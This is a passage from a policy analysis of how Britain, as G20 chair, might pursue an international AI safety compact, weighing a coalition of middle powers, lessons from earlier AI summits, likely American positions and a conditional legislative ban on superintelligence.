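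China has shown how it might respond. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned that they would run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Acting together would help protect the countries from retaliation, since a superpower can't easily punish forty of them at once. But it could offer the Dutch or the Koreans an exemption in return for leaving, and the coalition would then lose its best means of pressure.

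The coalition's import restrictions would also hurt its own members. British hospitals and banks would not be free to buy American models, as they would be under the Sobel bill. Aguirre (2026), the president of the Future of Life Institute, suggests a milder version in *Statement*, in which every country would exclude only companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A large market such as the EU might manage this, particularly if American companies preferred to comply rather than lose the sales.

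Amadori and colleagues expect the pressure on the superpowers to build as the coalition grows, until each sees that it could badly damage its rival by joining first. This is possible, and China might be the more likely of the two to join if it thought it was losing. But the US government would see a coalition that included China and excluded America as a Chinese project, and several members would have to choose between the agreement and their main military ally.

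Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal also has a timing problem. Economic pressure may be enough while superintelligence seems distant, but a superpower that thinks it is close to total victory may accept even complete isolation for a while. AISI now thinks self-improving AI may be approaching, and the coalition has no declared members yet.

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. They warn that if only cautious countries stop, others will carry on, and they think an agreement between these two would be enough to bring in or restrain everyone else. That is probably right, but it gives Britain nothing to do while the two governments refuse to agree.

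Other strategies for middle powers would conflict with a ban. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* advises them to secure access to American AI and build factories, robots and chips that AI will need, so that they keep some bargaining power. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers could build competitive frontier models by pooling their computers and researchers. A country that took Forethought's advice would want to stay on good terms with Washington, and one that joined the project proposed by the Forum might be doing work that the coalition had banned.

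### How the G20 works

The G20 has a major advantage over a coalition because it includes both leading AI states. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for 85% of the world's GDP and two-thirds of its people, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*. But the group has no charter or permanent staff, and it takes no votes. Members' leaders negotiate a declaration until nobody objects strongly enough to block it, and the declaration is not legally binding.

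The G20 chair decides which subjects get attention, who drafts the text and which guests come. Burnham wants to use these powers as governments did in the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 set up small working groups to agree principles that each country then applied at home. He told the UN in September that this method had worked, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). It did produce tougher bank rules that national regulators could enforce. But in 2008 the American government was frightened and wanted an agreement, and it hosted the first leaders' summit.

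Although the G20 works by consensus, it can also issue declarations that some members do not fully support. In 2017, after Trump had announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, the G20 leaders recorded his disagreement and the others reaffirmed their support for the agreement. In 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it, though Argentina would not endorse the text. When the United States took over as host, it excluded South Africa.

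Britain could therefore end up with an agreement that everyone except America accepts. Unlike the September call, it would include China, and a later American president could join. But most of the leading laboratories would be outside it, and Burnham would be on China's side in an argument with Trump.

### From Miami to Manchester

- **By 14 December 2026**, AISI is due to publish its proposed technical standards. They are the first detailed text that other governments will have to consider.
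- **On 14 and 15 December**, Trump hosts the leaders at his golf resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026).
- **During 2027**, British officials will chair the talks between ministers and experts.
- **On 27 and 28 November 2027**, leaders meet in Manchester, where Burnham hopes they will adopt the compact (IBTimes UK gives the dates).

The negotiators have 347 days between the two summits, and they will have other subjects to cover besides AI. An official told Reuters that Britain might also prioritise public debt, reform of the international financial system and development banks.

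Miami will be a difficult place to introduce safety standards. Trump's officials have cut the G20's working groups to four (Brazil had 22 in 2024) and put AI in the one on innovation. NDTV Profit describes an agenda focused more on using AI to raise productivity than on guardrails. However, the Americans also want to prevent a patchwork of national rules from holding back their companies. British officials could present AISI's standards as a way to avoid that, since a company would rather pass one test that twenty governments accept than a separate test for each.

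### What earlier AI summits achieved

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 produced two quite different agreements. In one, the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU recognised the "need for international action", according to the Bangkok Post's *UK, US, China sign AI safety pledge*. Britain's technology minister accepted that the summit was not meant to produce a blueprint for global legislation, and Britain had reportedly dropped more ambitious ideas, such as a new regulatory body, because other countries showed little enthusiasm.

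China did not attend the second day of the summit, when a smaller group of governments agreed with AI companies to test models before release (Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). That voluntary deal did more than the declaration, because it led to AISI's access to unreleased models. The summit also set up a panel of scientists under Yoshua Bengio to report on the state of AI.

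In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. As written, this was close to a conditional moratorium, but each company chose its own limits and nobody could punish it for ignoring them. The Paris declaration, which Britain and America refused to sign in February 2025, was a broad text on inclusive and sustainable AI.

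Texts with more signatories and broader wording required less of those who signed them. A call from more than 200 prominent people in September 2025 had a similar weakness. They wanted governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, but did not specify what the lines should be, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. That deadline is a few weeks away, and governments have not agreed on any red lines.

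Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry about AI governance. He takes this as evidence that states can cooperate on AI even when they disagree about everything else. But it may show only that diplomats choose their words carefully, since the same states were competing hard throughout those years. The G20 did set one useful precedent in 2019, when it adopted a set of non-binding AI principles while Trump was US president.

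### What Washington might sign

The best guide to what Trump would accept in Manchester is what his administration has already accepted elsewhere.

| Possible term in the compact | Relevant American position | Would Washington sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods for testing models | Bessent expects to exchange these with China | Probably |
| Warning other governments about serious incidents | It has agreed a channel with China | Probably |
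| Protecting models and chips from theft | It led the San Francisco Declaration | Yes, but China might object |
| Compulsory tests before release | Trump's executive order rules out compulsory licences for new models | Probably not |
| Human approval of the main decisions when AI designs its successor | None yet | Doubtful |
| A ban on superintelligence | Trump rejects global control of AI | No |

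A compact with only the first two terms would not stop a laboratory from doing anything, but it would still be worth having. Governments that test models in the same way can compare results, and an incident channel open to all members would be better than one between two rivals. The term on automated research would make the most difference to the danger AISI describes, so British negotiators should probably spend most of their effort on it.

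They could also copy the structure of Bletchley. All the leaders would sign a short statement that humans must keep control of AI, and willing leaders would also sign an annex with compulsory testing, inspections and perhaps a prohibition. Trump could ignore the annex without wrecking the summit. Britain has begun to build the relationships this would need. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada that covers common AI security standards and possible staff exchanges (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the text). In November it agreed with Norway to look for ways their initiatives could support each other, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

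### Would backing a ban help Britain as chair?

A chair with a clear aim can achieve more than one that only looks for common ground. If Britain asks only for what everybody already accepts, it will get another statement like the Bletchley Declaration. A British call for prohibition would also make compulsory testing look moderate.

But Britain would at first be alone in calling for a ban. The September call attracted its signatories partly by not mentioning a pause, and some of them might distance themselves from a chair that demanded a ban. Trump could also use the demand as an excuse to stay away from Manchester. Before their first meeting, Burnham said he wanted to assure the president that he would look for a "sweet spot" between alarm and no new guardrails. Backing the Sobel bill a few months later would look like going back on that.

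Another country could campaign for a ban while Britain chairs the G20 and acts as broker. Norway led the talks that produced the cluster munitions treaty, and it could lead a group of countries that favour a ban. If several governments backed a ban first, Britain would risk much less by joining them. Until they do, calling for a ban as chair would probably do the compact more harm than good.

This is no reason for Britain to stay out of the September call. The call's demands overlap heavily with Burnham's four principles, except that it makes testing compulsory. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described Britain as "noticeably absent" from it. The former Cabinet minister Darren Jones thought that the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington because AISI has special access to American models, but he saw no reason not to sign. He suggested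 that Britain then offer to broker an agreement with the Americans on how to apply the call. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that the technology secretary took a similar approach in April, promising to work with France, Germany and Canada and saying that this would not weaken ties with America.

### A promise with conditions

Britain could instead promise to ban superintelligence once certain other countries do. Burnham could make this promise and still chair the G20 as a broker, because he would be asking every member to accept the same terms as Britain. The promise would also answer the complaint that Britain was disarming alone.

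It is hard to choose the condition for Britain's promise to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so it is still not in force after thirty years. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions but named none of them, and it took effect within a year. If Britain's promise depended on the United States and China, either could prevent it from ever taking effect, but if it depended only on a number of countries, the ban could start without the two that matter most.

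Parliament could deal with this by attaching different conditions to different parts of a ban.

| Condition | What would come into force in Britain |
|---|---|
| None | A promise that no part of the British state will build superintelligence |
| A coalition reaches an agreed size | The ban on superintelligence and on automated AI research without human approval |
| The United States and China accept limits that others can check | The rules on hacking and other skills |

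Britain would then give up the least when it had the fewest partners. The middle row is the weakest, because the coalition might reach its agreed size while the leading laboratories carried on elsewhere. In that case Britain would have restricted some useful research for a limited gain in safety, though it would have acted alongside other states and would still have its own defensive tools.

Other governments would also have to believe the promise. An announcement by Burnham could lapse with his government, so an Act of Parliament would be better, although a later Parliament could repeal it. The Act would have to start the ban automatically once its condition was met, because British ministers often decide when a law comes into force, and sometimes they never bring it into force at all. In 1928 Parliament passed an Act to fix the date of Easter, and it has still not taken effect. To prevent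 that, the new Act could name an independent body to certify that the condition had been met, and give ministers a fixed number of days to challenge its evidence in court.

Even a fully credible promise would not frighten or tempt Washington. It would interest the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea more, because they control things the leading laboratories need and are just as unwilling to go first. If they passed similar laws with the same trigger, each would know the others had to act with it. In 2027, Britain could draft a model law with them outside the G20's formal meetings and see whether any would sign.
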